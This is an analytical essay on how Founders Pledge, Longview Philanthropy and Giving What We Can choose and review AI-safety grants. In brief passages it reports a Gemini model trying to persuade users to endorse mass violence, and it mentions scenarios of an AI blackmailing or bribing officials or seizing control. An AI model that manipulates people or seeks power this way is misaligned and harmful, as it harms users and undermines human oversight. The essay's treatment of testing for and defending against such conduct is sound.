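Founders Pledge applied this approach to AI in a guide for philanthropists, supported by a 140-page technical report. The researcher Tom Barnes wrote the guide and announced it in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving. Barnes had spent part of that year on secondment to the UK government as an AI policy expert and came away convinced that governments were unprepared.

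The argument runs as follows. Highly capable AI will probably arrive within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. It could cause harm, possibly even a global catastrophe. AI companies are racing to build it without enough caution, and the governments that should restrain them lack money and expertise, and may end up serving the companies' interests. Philanthropists should therefore fill the gap. The last step needs more support than the summary gives it, because a government's weakness doesn't show that a small nonprofit can make up for it.

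In the comments on Founders Pledge's announcement, Matthew Barnett disputed the earlier steps of the argument. The guide compares AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers and leave others to suffer the harm. Barnett replied that an AI company's owners would die in an extinction too, so the main problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do. If the problem is that companies harm others, a tax or regulation might help, but if it is that they don't know the danger, more research might be better. He is only partly right about the incentives. The owners would share the risk with 8 billion people while keeping most of the profits, and a company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway gains little safety by waiting.

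Barnett also disputed the technical report's claim that people must give a powerful AI safe goals on the first try. He argued that early general systems are too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will get many tries and learn from each. He also argued that an AI that wants resources might get them through trade and the law, as most people do, so different goals need not lead to violence. Barnes answered a question in the same thread about what "advanced AI" meant but did not reply to Barnett. Donors persuaded by Barnett could still support much of what the guide recommends, though they would probably put testing and research ahead of preparations for an AI takeover.

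Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* names four priorities and four organizations, which it says cover the priorities respectively. The order of the two lists gives these pairs:

| Priority | Recommended organization | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Global resilience | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Advises the UK government on extreme risks |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) | Legal research and advice for policymakers |
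| Coordination among major players | Effective Institutions Project | Works on how powerful institutions make decisions |
| Technical safety research | FAR.AI | Finds and fixes weaknesses in AI models |

The match is inexact in places. CLTR spends much of its time advising officials, so it would fit equally well under government capacity. Founders Pledge had also recommended CLTR in August 2023, ten months before the publication of the guide that was supposed to lead to the recommendation.

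Resilience is the most unusual of the four priorities. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* compares AI safety to fire safety, where people try to prevent fires but also install alarms and plan evacuations. For AI, the layers are prevention (stopping the release of a dangerous system), response (stopping the system from gaining widespread power) and resilience (stopping a global disaster from becoming an existential one). Resilience measures include ways to shut systems down quickly, training for officials whom an AI might blackmail or bribe, and keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. One proposal would guarantee a misaligned AI some resources so that it has less reason to seize control.

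A hypothetical example shows why resilience, the neglected layer, could be the best buy. Suppose prevention fails 20% of the time, response then fails 50% of the time, and resilience then fails 50% of the time. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Halving any one of the three failure rates halves the result, so a donor gets the most from funding whichever is cheapest to halve. Founders Pledge thinks this may well be resilience, because few funders support it and governments already know how to plan for emergencies. But an AI that has got past the first two layers is probably very capable, and governments' experience with hazards that can't plan against them, such as fires, may not carry over.

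Founders Pledge's report *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* is an example of its recommendations. Founders Pledge values LawAI because lawmakers need legal experts to write AI rules that are precise and can survive a challenge in court. LawAI also trains lawyers, some of whom have moved into influential policy jobs. As with MATS, though, some might have got there without the training. Founders Pledge says LawAI could use "considerable additional funding" for research, policy and operations staff, but it gives no amount, so a donor can't tell whether the need is nearer $50,000 or $5 million.

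### The fund's grants before 2026

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) is Founders Pledge's pooled fund in this area and is open to any donor. Founders Pledge launched it with a special focus on relations between the great powers, on the theory that these shape most other large risks. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists, without weights, what the managers consider when judging a grant: what would happen without it, whether partners are trustworthy, whether the work could do harm or spread dangerous information, gaps in funding, the strength of the organization, and how soon the opportunity will pass.

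The managers often design a project themselves and then find somebody to run it, as they did with a $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*, the researchers would study how the US government could spot dangerous AI abilities early and contain an incident. They would also consider stronger whistleblower protections and a safety review board. Founders Pledge chose CNAS for its access to senior officials and because several former staff had taken senior national security jobs. In 2024 Founders Pledge also coordinated $300,000, partly from the fund and partly from a group of donors, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's work on AI competition between the United States and China.

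The diplomatic focus is clear in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. The fund made ten grants that year, worth about $1.68 million. Seven of them, worth about $990,000, dealt wholly or largely with AI:

- $250,000 to CNAS for talks on AI between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make much of the equipment that advanced AI needs;
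- $200,000 to INHR for US-Chinese talks on advanced AI and biosecurity;
- $150,000 to the Institute for Progress for a government placement in AI and biosecurity;
- $140,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology to plan new US-Chinese talks;
- $100,000 to the Tarbell Center for about 14 stories on AI and a year's salary for one journalist;
- $100,000 to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy to teach arms control experts about AI;
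- $50,000 to the Brookings and Hoover institutions to brief US officials on their talks with China.

None of this money went to technical safety research, one of the guide's four priorities. Donations to the fund in 2025 mostly paid for diplomacy.

The GCR Fund, which received $8.25 million in 2025, accounts for only part of the money that Founders Pledge influences. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* puts the total for the whole program at $10.8 million, which also includes direct gifts from members and gifts to a separate fund that invests for the distant future. The GCR Fund's managers also advise outside philanthropists, who pay for grants themselves. The largest of these "advised grants" on the fund's page, including $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment in January 2024, are bigger than any grant the GCR Fund itself made in 2025.

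### The five AI grants of early 2026

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge shifted its emphasis to testing AI models. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by the researcher Sammy Martin, describes five grants. For two grants, Founders Pledge states how much came from the fund and how much from its members, and the totals match only the grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research.

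| Recipient | From the fund | From members | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people |
| Apart Research | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Measures of manipulation for the EU |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | – | $63,000 | Public dashboard of test results |
| CLTR | $100,000 | – | $100,000 | Polling and communications in the UK |
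| Future Matters | $301,600 | – | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organizations |
| **Total** | **$964,600** | **$200,000** | **$1,164,600** | |

Members' gifts may have added less than the table suggests. The fund held $7.46 million in December 2025 and could probably have paid for all five grants alone. If it would have done so, the members' $200,000 in effect left the fund with that much more for later grants, which may have nothing to do with AI.

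The two largest testing grants depended on a deadline of August 2, 2026, when the EU AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce the rules it oversees for the most advanced models. Founders Pledge believed the office had authority over manipulation but not enough staff to test for it, and that the nonprofits helping it needed money before the deadline. Among the major AI companies, only Google tracked manipulation as a formal danger in its published safety framework.

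FAR.AI had the best evidence of past success. Its researchers found that Google's Gemini would refuse a direct request to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it. After FAR.AI told Google, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Barnett had expected this kind of repeated testing and correction. The new grant pays FAR.AI's integrity team to run tests for a group of organizations working with the EU AI Office. Apart Research, another nonprofit, was running a six-month task force for the same office, and its grant pays for a team to produce the measures that regulators need.

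The deadline is a good reason to move quickly, but the office still needed tests after August 2, so one that arrived in October would have lost two months of use. Having tests early might be worth much more than two extra months of use if they set the pattern for later ones, though Founders Pledge doesn't make this argument. The success of the two grants is also closely linked, because together they put $700,000, or 60% of the total, into testing one kind of behavior for one regulator. If the office doesn't use the results, both grants will have achieved much less. Donors who worry more about AI-designed bioweapons, which Martin's post also predicts, might have preferred to spread the money.

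FAR.AI may also not have needed the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026) announced commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff and start a team to work with policymakers and AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU. Founders Pledge doesn't mention the $30 million. Some of it may have been tied to other projects or spread over several years, and the integrity team may have had an urgent gap that nobody else would fill. But if there was a 70% chance that FAR.AI would have found the money elsewhere, most of the grant's expected value comes from whatever else FAR.AI could then afford.

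There is a similar question about the EU, which can afford to pay for its own tests. A regulator that gets free help from charities has less reason to ask for a larger budget. Founders Pledge answers that the office needed outside expertise at once, which is a better reason to help in 2026 than to help permanently.

Two teams can give the same model the same test and get different scores because they set the test up differently and didn't record how. To address this, the EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members and is hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, wrote a standard format for results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has adopted the format. The $63,000 grant pays for a dashboard where officials can compare models. This looks like a cheap way to build on something that already works, though the coalition's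 hosts might have found the money themselves. The dashboard will be useful only if developers and researchers keep supplying results.

The last two grants are meant to protect what already exists. Founders Pledge feared that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, was weakening. It funded CLTR to run opinion polls, do press work and coordinate messages among groups that favor AI safety, reasoning that defending the institute costs far less than rebuilding it. CLTR had already placed stories in the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* and on BBC Radio. But press coverage doesn't show that ministers changed their minds, and if the institute survives, it will be hard to tell whether CLTR's work was the reason.

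CLTR also had other funding. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a grant of £4 million over three years and an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. General support can pay for polls, so CLTR might have run the campaign without Founders Pledge. But if the matching offer was still open, the $100,000 could have brought in another $100,000. Founders Pledge argues that its independence lets it support work that the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely linked to particular groups to fund. A public campaign to defend a government body could be an example, though Founders Pledge doesn't say whether any large funder turned it down.

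Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, runs groups in which organizations working on AI policy and biosecurity share information and plan together. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks by itself, dozens of organizations each worked out a response alone, duplicated effort and contradicted one another in public. Founders Pledge wanted to avoid a repeat. Other organizations had already handed two of the groups to Future Matters because they couldn't keep running them, which is decent evidence that the groups are needed.

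Split evenly, the grant comes to $2,320 for each of the 130 organizations. They don't pay this themselves, probably because each benefits whether or not it contributes, and a donor who pays for all of them solves that problem. But coordination can go too far, because if 130 organizations agree on a message that is wrong, fewer people are left to point out the error.

The five grants follow the guide's priorities only roughly. FAR.AI, recommended for technical research, got money to help a regulator, and CLTR, recommended for resilience, got money for a campaign to protect a testing institute. The coordination grant went to nonprofits rather than to talks between major powers. Events in 2026, especially the EU deadline and the release of Mythos, seem to have shaped the choices more than the 2024 categories did. This may well be sensible in a fast-moving field, but it means donors to the fund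 can't use the guide to predict where their money will go. In October 2026 the fund made three more grants, and the only one directly about AI was $100,000 for talks on how AI affects nuclear risk.

### Results and failures

Founders Pledge promised to follow the CNAS preparedness project and share what effects it had. The project appears to have produced at least a report, since CNAS (2025) thanks Founders Pledge for making its November study of AI preparedness possible. It is less clear whether the US government acted on it, because the fund's 2025 impact report covers the newer CNAS grant for talks in Asia but doesn't mention the earlier project.

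The impact report generally describes what grantees set out to do, and it names no grant that failed. Because the fund makes hits-based bets, a year of ten grants with no disappointments probably means that it is too early to know or that the disappointments went unreported. *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* doesn't show which grants failed either. It gives a line on each grantee's work and omits some grantees for confidentiality. Founders Pledge offers the usual defense of hits-based giving and adds that past success in policy work is a poor guide to the future. These are fair reasons to tolerate failed grants, but they don't justify leaving those grants out of a report to donors.

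Founders Pledge already makes internal forecasts about every charity it recommends, such as how much money the charity will raise. It could publish these forecasts a year later alongside the actual results. Donors would then learn how well its researchers predict, even if nobody can measure the charities' effect on extinction risk.

For now, donors have to trust the managers, with few outside checks. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* states that the organization doesn't currently recommend the fund, because Founders Pledge isn't among the evaluators the organization has investigated and chosen to rely on. The managers have also changed. Libbie Prescott led the program in 2025, and Christian Ruhl co-led the fund that year and for part of 2026. Prescott, Ruhl and Barnes were not on the team that Founders Pledge listed in September 2026.

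The turnover matters more than usual because so much of the fund's money was unspent. Three-quarters of all the money it had received by the end of 2025 arrived that year, and its December balance would have covered more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate. Founders Pledge said it would spend most of the money in the coming quarters. The five AI grants used about 13% of it. People who gave in 2025 because they trusted Prescott and Ruhl may find that somebody else chooses where much of the rest goes.

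## Longview Philanthropy: advice to major donors and its public and private funds

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors. It writes out the best case against every grant it recommends, whereas Founders Pledge publishes almost none of the objections its reviewers raise against an AI grant. But many of Longview's recommendations stay private. From August 2022 Longview also ran the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), a pooled fund open to everyone, which it decided to close in 2026.

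### From a longlist to a grant

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a process that starts with problems, as Founders Pledge's does. Staff look for ones that are large, neglected and open to quick progress, then for the parts of each where more money would help most. Before COVID-19, for example, they looked for projects that could speed up vaccine production.

They then make a longlist of projects from their own research and from a network of experts, some of whom run large foundations or hold high government office. When the ECF opened, it took no applications, so a good project unknown to the network would probably have gone unfunded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), by contrast, accepted applications from anyone.

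Longview investigates the most promising projects in two stages. Staff first ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are, how similar work has turned out, and how the grant might fail or do harm. In the second stage, they settle the open questions, get a final budget and write down concrete predictions about the results.

Longview recommends a grant if at least two members of the team consider it exceptional. This rule becomes less strict as more people judge each grant. Suppose each grantmaker independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a mediocre project for an exceptional one. Two grantmakers would both make the mistake 1% of the time, but in a group of ten, at least two would make it 26% of the time. Longview had two AI grantmakers in early 2025, and Longview Philanthropy's *About* now lists ten people in its AI program.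 The real effect is surely smaller, because colleagues share information and probably don't all assess every grant. Longview doesn't say what happens when two people are convinced and the rest object.

The donor gets a written report with the main premises, the evidence, the case against the grant and Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway. The report also includes numerical predictions; Founders Pledge makes predictions too, but keeps them internal. A donor who has read 20 of Longview's reports can check how often the outcomes it thought 70% likely happened. That tests Longview's judgment better than the success or failure of any single grant.

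If the donor agrees, Longview checks the organization's governance and legal registration and asks about any big changes ahead. The grant comes from the donor or from one of Longview's funds. Staff later check in with the organization and consider, among other things, whether they would make the same grant again. They investigate again before renewing it. Giving What We Can inspected some of Longview's files in 2023 and generally saw the process working as intended (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report*).

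### What donors get for $1 million, $100,000 or less

In early 2025 Longview added a service for donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. That left it with three levels:

| Size of gift | What Longview offered in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Over $1 million a year | Teaching, introductions to experts and other philanthropists, a personal giving strategy, grant recommendations, due diligence, reports on results |
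| Over $100,000 a year to AI safety | An introductory call, Longview's top AI recommendations, access to the private Frontier AI Fund |
| Any amount | The ECF |

Donors at the top level can start with no knowledge of AI. Those at the middle level must already accept the case for giving to AI safety, so Longview doesn't have to teach them. Longview matches these donors with grants that suit their location or industry, since some projects can take money only from certain kinds of donor.

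Longview told these donors that funding gaps can make an extra donation several times more valuable than one from an existing donor, but it gave no calculation. The invented example of the $100,000 gift suggests that such a large difference is possible, but only if the project is much better or the displaced grant would have done little good.

Longview doesn't charge donors for any of this, so it has no fees to protect by flattering them. *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the EA Forum, lists some of the people and foundations who cover its running costs, including Open Philanthropy. However, this means that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, was helping to pay for advice on which gaps its own funding had left.

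### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Giving What We Can had the idea for the public fund and asked Longview to choose the grants. They first named it the Longtermism Fund, after the view that improving the lives of future generations is a moral priority. William MacAskill's book about longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, was about to come out, and *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (2022) presented donating to the fund as something the book's readers could do. The LTFF already existed, but it often backed individuals and very new projects whose value was hard for a newcomer to see. The founders hoped that, in the best case, the new fund would grow as GiveWell had.

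Longview required projects to meet its usual standards and applied two further tests. The first was whether a project had a *legible* theory of change, meaning that a wide range of donors could follow the case for it. The second was whether the project would benefit from many donors, for instance because it needed to show that it was independent of AI companies or of one big foundation. In 2023 a project could qualify by passing either test. By late 2025 Longview required a legible and public case, while grantees "often, though not always" passed the second test.

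A reader of the launch announcement suspected that the best projects would fall below the bar for legibility. Suppose a project that is hard to explain would do 8 points of good per $100,000, and the best legible one would do 6. The rule then loses 2 points unless another funder supports the first project. Other readers replied that skilled grantmakers could refer such projects elsewhere, and that the LTFF and a grant program financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX already supported them. FTX collapsed three months later, and the LTFF closed in 2026, so the reply depended more and more on Longview's private money.

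Another reader noticed that none of the fund's managers seemed to have much background in AI. Giving What We Can answered that all of Longview would contribute, along with outside experts. When the fund closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* listed four managers: the chief executive, Simran Dhaliwal, one AI specialist, and two people from the nuclear weapons program. One of the latter two had also done policy research with OpenAI.

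AI nevertheless took a growing part of the money. The fund's first round, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), gave away $175,000. Longview lists grants of $732,000 for 2023 and about $1.29 million for 2024. These are the ones that dealt wholly or partly with AI:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $70,000 | Academic research on AI safety |
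| 2023 | METR | $220,000 | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| 2023 | Harvard University | $110,000 | Research on how AI models work inside |
| 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | Finding weaknesses in AI systems |
| 2024 | Six European civil society organizations | $733,000 | Work on the EU AI Act |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | $150,000 | Advice on AI and biosecurity policy |

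The rest of the 2024 money went to the Council on Strategic Risks, for work on deterrence without nuclear weapons, and to Pacific Forum, for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese.

Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) gives an idea of how much of its reasoning Longview shared with the public. Readers learned that METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude before their release, that it needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months, and that Longview liked its plan and early progress. For the Harvard grant, Longview cited excellent reviews of the professors' earlier work and said the money would mostly pay for computers and graduate students. These reasons are sensible, but the public got neither a case against the grants nor a forecast of their results.

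In 2024, Longview gave donors one-line updates on what became of the grants. Most were flattering, but one said plainly that the Carnegie Endowment, which had received $52,000 to study how a conflict might escalate to nuclear war and to try to estimate the likelihoods, had found the risks highly uncertain.

### The grants for the EU's Code of Practice

The six European organizations received 57% of the ECF's 2024 grants, an average of about $122,000 each. They were invited to help draft the Code of Practice, which describes how companies that develop the most capable AI models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Longview described the money as emergency support and hoped that later ECF grants would follow the same pattern.

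It gave three reasons. Outside experts were helping to decide how a major AI law would work in practice, and any donor could understand why that mattered. The groups would be more credible if they didn't depend on a single interest. The ECF also had cash available immediately.

The argument about speed is the most convincing, because a group that finds money after the drafting has finished can no longer influence the draft. The tests that Founders Pledge paid for in 2026 were less time-sensitive, since the EU AI Office could still use them after its August deadline.

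Independence is more complicated because, although the money came from many donors, one organization chose who got it. An opponent in Brussels who distrusted foreign AI philanthropy could object to Longview as easily as to a foundation, though the groups could at least point to a large pool of donors rather than one rich backer. It is hard to establish whether the groups changed the code, because companies and other experts were also pressing their views on it. Like Founders Pledge two years later, Longview put more than half of a round of grants into one European process, so its donors' results that year depended heavily on how that process went.

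The grant to CLTR fits the test on diverse funding better than any test of urgent need. CLTR has also received far more from Open Philanthropy, so the ECF's $150,000 probably mattered more to it as evidence that it had other funders than as income.

### The 2025 grants

The ECF received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). That averages about $690 per donor, though the amounts were uneven. By October, about $600,000 had come through Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which had collected the money from many people.

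The fund made six grants that year, and by Longview's description all of them involved AI. Some recipients worked on policy in the United States and Europe, for example by training people for government jobs or arranging talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Others researched what AI systems can do, whether they could help somebody make a biological weapon, and how rapid progress would affect society. Based on Longview's totals, these six grants and any made in the first part of 2026 add up to roughly $1.3 million.

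A donor who had joined in 2022 to support work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war was by now paying mostly for AI policy and research. Pandemics were still covered, but as one of the risks that AI might make worse. The shift was visible in Longview's annual reports and probably reflects where Longview saw the greatest need.

### The Frontier AI Fund and its private reports

The ECF was a small part of Longview's work. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, over 30 times what the ECF took in. Some of this went through the Frontier AI Fund, which started in late 2024 and had raised $8.6 million by early 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations, an average of about $617,000 each. The fund paid out more than three times as much in those nine months as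 the ECF granted in four years. The remaining $8.9 million was still available for later grants.

The 18 recipients work on research, engineering, communications, advocacy and bringing new people into the field. Longview says the fund can start new organizations and respond to emergencies. It names the recipients only in its report on the first grants, which it offers to people considering giving over $100,000.

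Longview says that it can support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects" this way because the reports go only to donors. For example, a hypothetical new group might want to persuade a state legislature to require safety tests for AI models. Its director is brilliant but has never managed anyone, and its plan depends on two undecided lawmakers. A candid public report would embarrass the director and show the group's opponents whom to lobby. Longview could leave those details out, but then the report would no longer explain the grant. In a private report, it can include them and let the donors decide whether to accept the risk.

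Donors at this level have also usually agreed to take risks. If seven of ten grants fail, a donor who has read the original forecasts may find that acceptable, while someone who gave $50 after reading a book about future generations might conclude that the managers are incompetent.

The ECF's record consists of grants that were easy to explain, so public donors can learn little from it about how well Longview judges difficult grants, where its expertise should matter most. Outsiders also can't correct mistakes in a report they never see, whereas readers caught a wrong figure in the student's estimate of the value of AI safety researchers.

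Another private fund, the Digital Sentience Fund, supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In the comments on Longview's 2025 post, a reader endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not this one, fearing that it would recruit people to study today's chatbots instead of the minds that might fill the distant future. The fund's manager replied that recruitment had to be broad because there were hardly any specialists in the subject yet, and said that about half of recent grants went to building the field and 40% to research. The reader was "somewhat glad" to hear this but still doubted that broad recruitment would help. Neither changed their position, but this small amount of openness let potential donors see what the disagreement was about.

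Small donors may have supported some of the private work without knowing it. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* warned that many of the fund's grants would be fungible. If a grant freed money in the Frontier AI Fund, Longview could spend it on something riskier. Donors who trusted Longview completely would have been pleased with that result, but those who chose the ECF because they wanted to understand where their money went had reason to be less happy.

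### Why the public fund closed

Longview says it closed the ECF because a public fund that covers several causes takes sustained time and attention to run well, and because it thinks its own strength is advising major donors. By the time it closed, the fund had granted more than $3.5 million.

The ECF had raised about $750,000 in total from 598 donors by August 2023, and it raised about $1.5 million in 2025 alone. It was still far smaller than GiveWell. One new client giving $1.5 million would match the fund's income for 2025.

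Closing the ECF saves less work than the comparison suggests, because most of the research behind its grants was work Longview did for its large donors anyway. The extra work was finding grants that passed the two tests and explaining them to the public, which had been a struggle from the start. The founders planned to make grants about once a quarter but by early 2024 were making them about twice a year, and Giving What We Can apologized for publishing the August 2023 report two months late. In November 2023 Giving What We Can stopped writing the reports so that it could assess Longview more impartially, and Longview had to write them itself.

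Longview's reasoning is plausible if a week of a grantmaker's time moves more money when spent with one rich family than on the ECF. But the argument for the European grants was that some groups need many donors, and Longview's private funds can't provide those the way a public fund can, however much they raise. Closing the ECF also leaves small donors without a Longview fund for AI, although they can still give to its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Giving What We Can also lost one of its two recommended grantmakers in this area. Longview refers its former donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, although it hasn't evaluated that fund in depth.

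Donations that reached Giving What We Can by September 30, 2026 count towards a final round of grants. Longview promised a final report on the fund before the end of the year, and in late November its closure notice still listed the report as planned.

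## How Giving What We Can reviews other evaluators

Giving What We Can recommended Longview's public fund after reviewing it in 2023, the first year it formally investigated the evaluators it relied on. It says it had previously chosen evaluators for their public reputation and because their stated approach seemed to fit its donors' goals.

Giving What We Can reviews evaluators because it doesn't have the staff to review charities. In late 2023 it had two people working directly on its recommendations, and the United States alone has more than a million charities. More than a dozen evaluators already compare charities by impact, but some recommend different charities for the same problem, so donors still have to decide which evaluator to believe. Giving What We Can also expects a review of an evaluator to stay accurate longer than a review of a charity, because evaluators usually change their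 methods more slowly than charities change their projects.

### The bar

At the start of the 2023 reviews, the researchers asked whether each evaluator "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities" for donors with some plausible worldview. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim this if it were taken literally. Townsend explains that the researchers had meant only that none of the other options they had evaluated was clearly better in expectation. They changed the wording to say that they select the evaluators "best able to help donors maximise their impact." The new wording is vaguer than Townsend's explanation, which appears only in a footnote.

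If Giving What We Can already relies on an evaluator in a cause area, its researchers compare a new evaluator's marginal grants or recommendations with that evaluator's (Whitfield, 2024, *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*). If it doesn't rely on any evaluator there, the new one only has to be plausibly among the best options that donors can easily find to meet the bar.

So the same fund could pass in one area and fail in another. Suppose its next $100,000 would do 5 points of good. It should fail if Giving What We Can already relies on a fund that would do 7 points with the same money, but it could pass if the best known alternative would do 4. A recommendation doesn't mean that a fund meets a fixed standard of quality.

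It also doesn't mean that the fund's cause is better than others. A reader asked what Giving What We Can would tell a donor with $1 million who had no preferred cause and wanted to defer completely. Giving What We Can replied that it would probably suggest splitting the money equally between its funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

### Choosing whom to review

In 2023 Giving What We Can surveyed 16 organizations that raise money for effective charities, most of them large national ones. It asked which evaluators they didn't yet rely on but might after a positive review. Six named Longview, and only the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for charities that improve people's wellbeing, was named more often. Giving What We Can also considered where its own donors gave and whose advice they had followed before.

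Giving What We Can reviewed two evaluators in each of the three cause areas, which let it compare them and still spend enough time on each. For catastrophic risks it chose the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), to which its donors had given the most, and Longview. It therefore did not review Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

Each review took about 10 researcher-days, including planning, correspondence and discussion. In 2025 the average rose to about 20 days.

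### The procedure

Giving What We Can's researchers begin with a general list of questions, such as whose interests the evaluator counts and how it measures impact, and then ask for documents. From these they pick the *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would settle whether to rely on the evaluator. They send the cruxes to the evaluator, sometimes revise them based on its response, and investigate until they feel able to justify a decision. They don't use a uniform scoring system, and they may stop early.

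Since 2024, Giving What We Can has also consulted outside experts after choosing the cruxes and again after reaching preliminary conclusions. In 2023, experts mostly commented at the end, when it was harder to change the direction of a review.

In 2023, Giving What We Can's researchers decided that Movement Grants, a grant program run by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), was slightly worse than EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, partly because ACE seemed to favor projects in countries with few animal advocates even when the projects had little chance of growing. When they reviewed the program in 2024, whether this was still true was one of six questions that their conclusion depended on.

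ACE handed over its records on 287 of 324 applications, with scores and reviewers' comments. Whitfield describes three checks:

- In ACE's scoring model, neglected countries got a bonus worth 13% of one score, which itself made up about a quarter of the total. The bonus was therefore only about 3% of an applicant's final score.
- The share of grant money going to sub-Saharan Africa, where the researchers had found the most worrying grants in 2023, had fallen from 33% to 8%.
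- ACE's reasoning on grants in Thailand, Hungary and Ghana was based on clear plans with some potential to grow.

Whitfield considered the last check the strongest evidence. The fall in Africa's share shows that ACE changed its choices, but not that the new ones were better. ACE had also dropped its limit of $50,000 per grant, which had kept it from fully funding its best applicants. The researchers concluded that they could no longer justify ranking either program above the other, so they recommended both and split the money in their animal fund equally between them.

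A weakness of this conclusion is that the researchers compared ACE's work in 2024 with the Animal Welfare Fund's work in 2023, so they would have missed any improvement the fund made after that.

### Evaluators that Giving What We Can turned down

Giving What We Can has turned down several well-regarded evaluators:

| Year | Relied on or recommended | Not relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GiveWell; Animal Welfare Fund; LTFF; ECF | ACE's charity recommendations; ACE's Movement Grants; Happier Lives Institute (review stopped early) |
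| 2024 | ACE's Movement Grants | ACE's charity recommendations; Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund |
| 2025 | GiveWell | Happier Lives Institute |

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* explains that Animal Charity Evaluators' (ACE's) process for recommending charities didn't sufficiently measure marginal cost-effectiveness. ACE looked mainly at what a charity was already doing, while the researchers wanted to know what the next donation would pay for. They stressed that they were criticizing the process and that the charities might be excellent.

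Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) accepted many of the criticisms but thought that Giving What We Can underestimated how hard it is to estimate what additional donations would achieve. ACE recommends each charity for two years and doesn't control how most of the resulting donations are spent, because they go straight to the charity. After Giving What We Can turned it down a second time, ACE (2024) doubted whether anyone who recommends whole animal charities could compete with a fund that pays for particular projects. GiveWell is the only evaluator to have passed with a list of recommended charities, which gives this doubt some support.

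In 2023 Giving What We Can did recommend one charity from ACE's list, The Humane League, for its campaigns to get companies to treat chickens better. Its researchers hadn't investigated the charity themselves but thought that ACE's endorsement and evidence from three other organizations made a strong enough case. A reader complained that they were favoring whatever was easiest to document. Giving What We Can conceded "some implicit measurability bias," because ACE's other charities might have been as good but lacked the same evidence. It withdrew the recommendation in 2024 because the evidence was out of date.

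Giving What We Can's rejection of Founders Pledge's health fund caused the sharpest dispute. The fund aimed to make only grants at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* reports that Giving What We Can checked the calculations behind three grants and found errors and poorly justified guesses that could bring the results below that level. The fund's senior researcher had also just left, and Founders Pledge didn't have enough internal review to reassure Giving What We Can about her successor's work.

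Founders Pledge's research director doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass such a test. The fund often gave $50,000 to $200,000 to young charities, and perfecting those estimates would have left less time to find others. The researcher who had left took responsibility for most or all of the errors, but pointed out that GiveWell had later supported some of the same charities. GiveWell's support is better evidence of good judgment than an error-free spreadsheet would be, although it doesn't show how the fund's other grants turned out.

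Giving What We Can replied that it accepts rough calculations if they use cautious assumptions and still clear the bar, but that it had found problems too often in these three. Another reader explained why such errors matter. If 100 possible grants are each really worth about 10 points, and a hurried evaluator's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 3, the 16 highest estimates will average between 14 and 15. If the evaluator funds those 16, its grants will look well above the bar when they are only level with it, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

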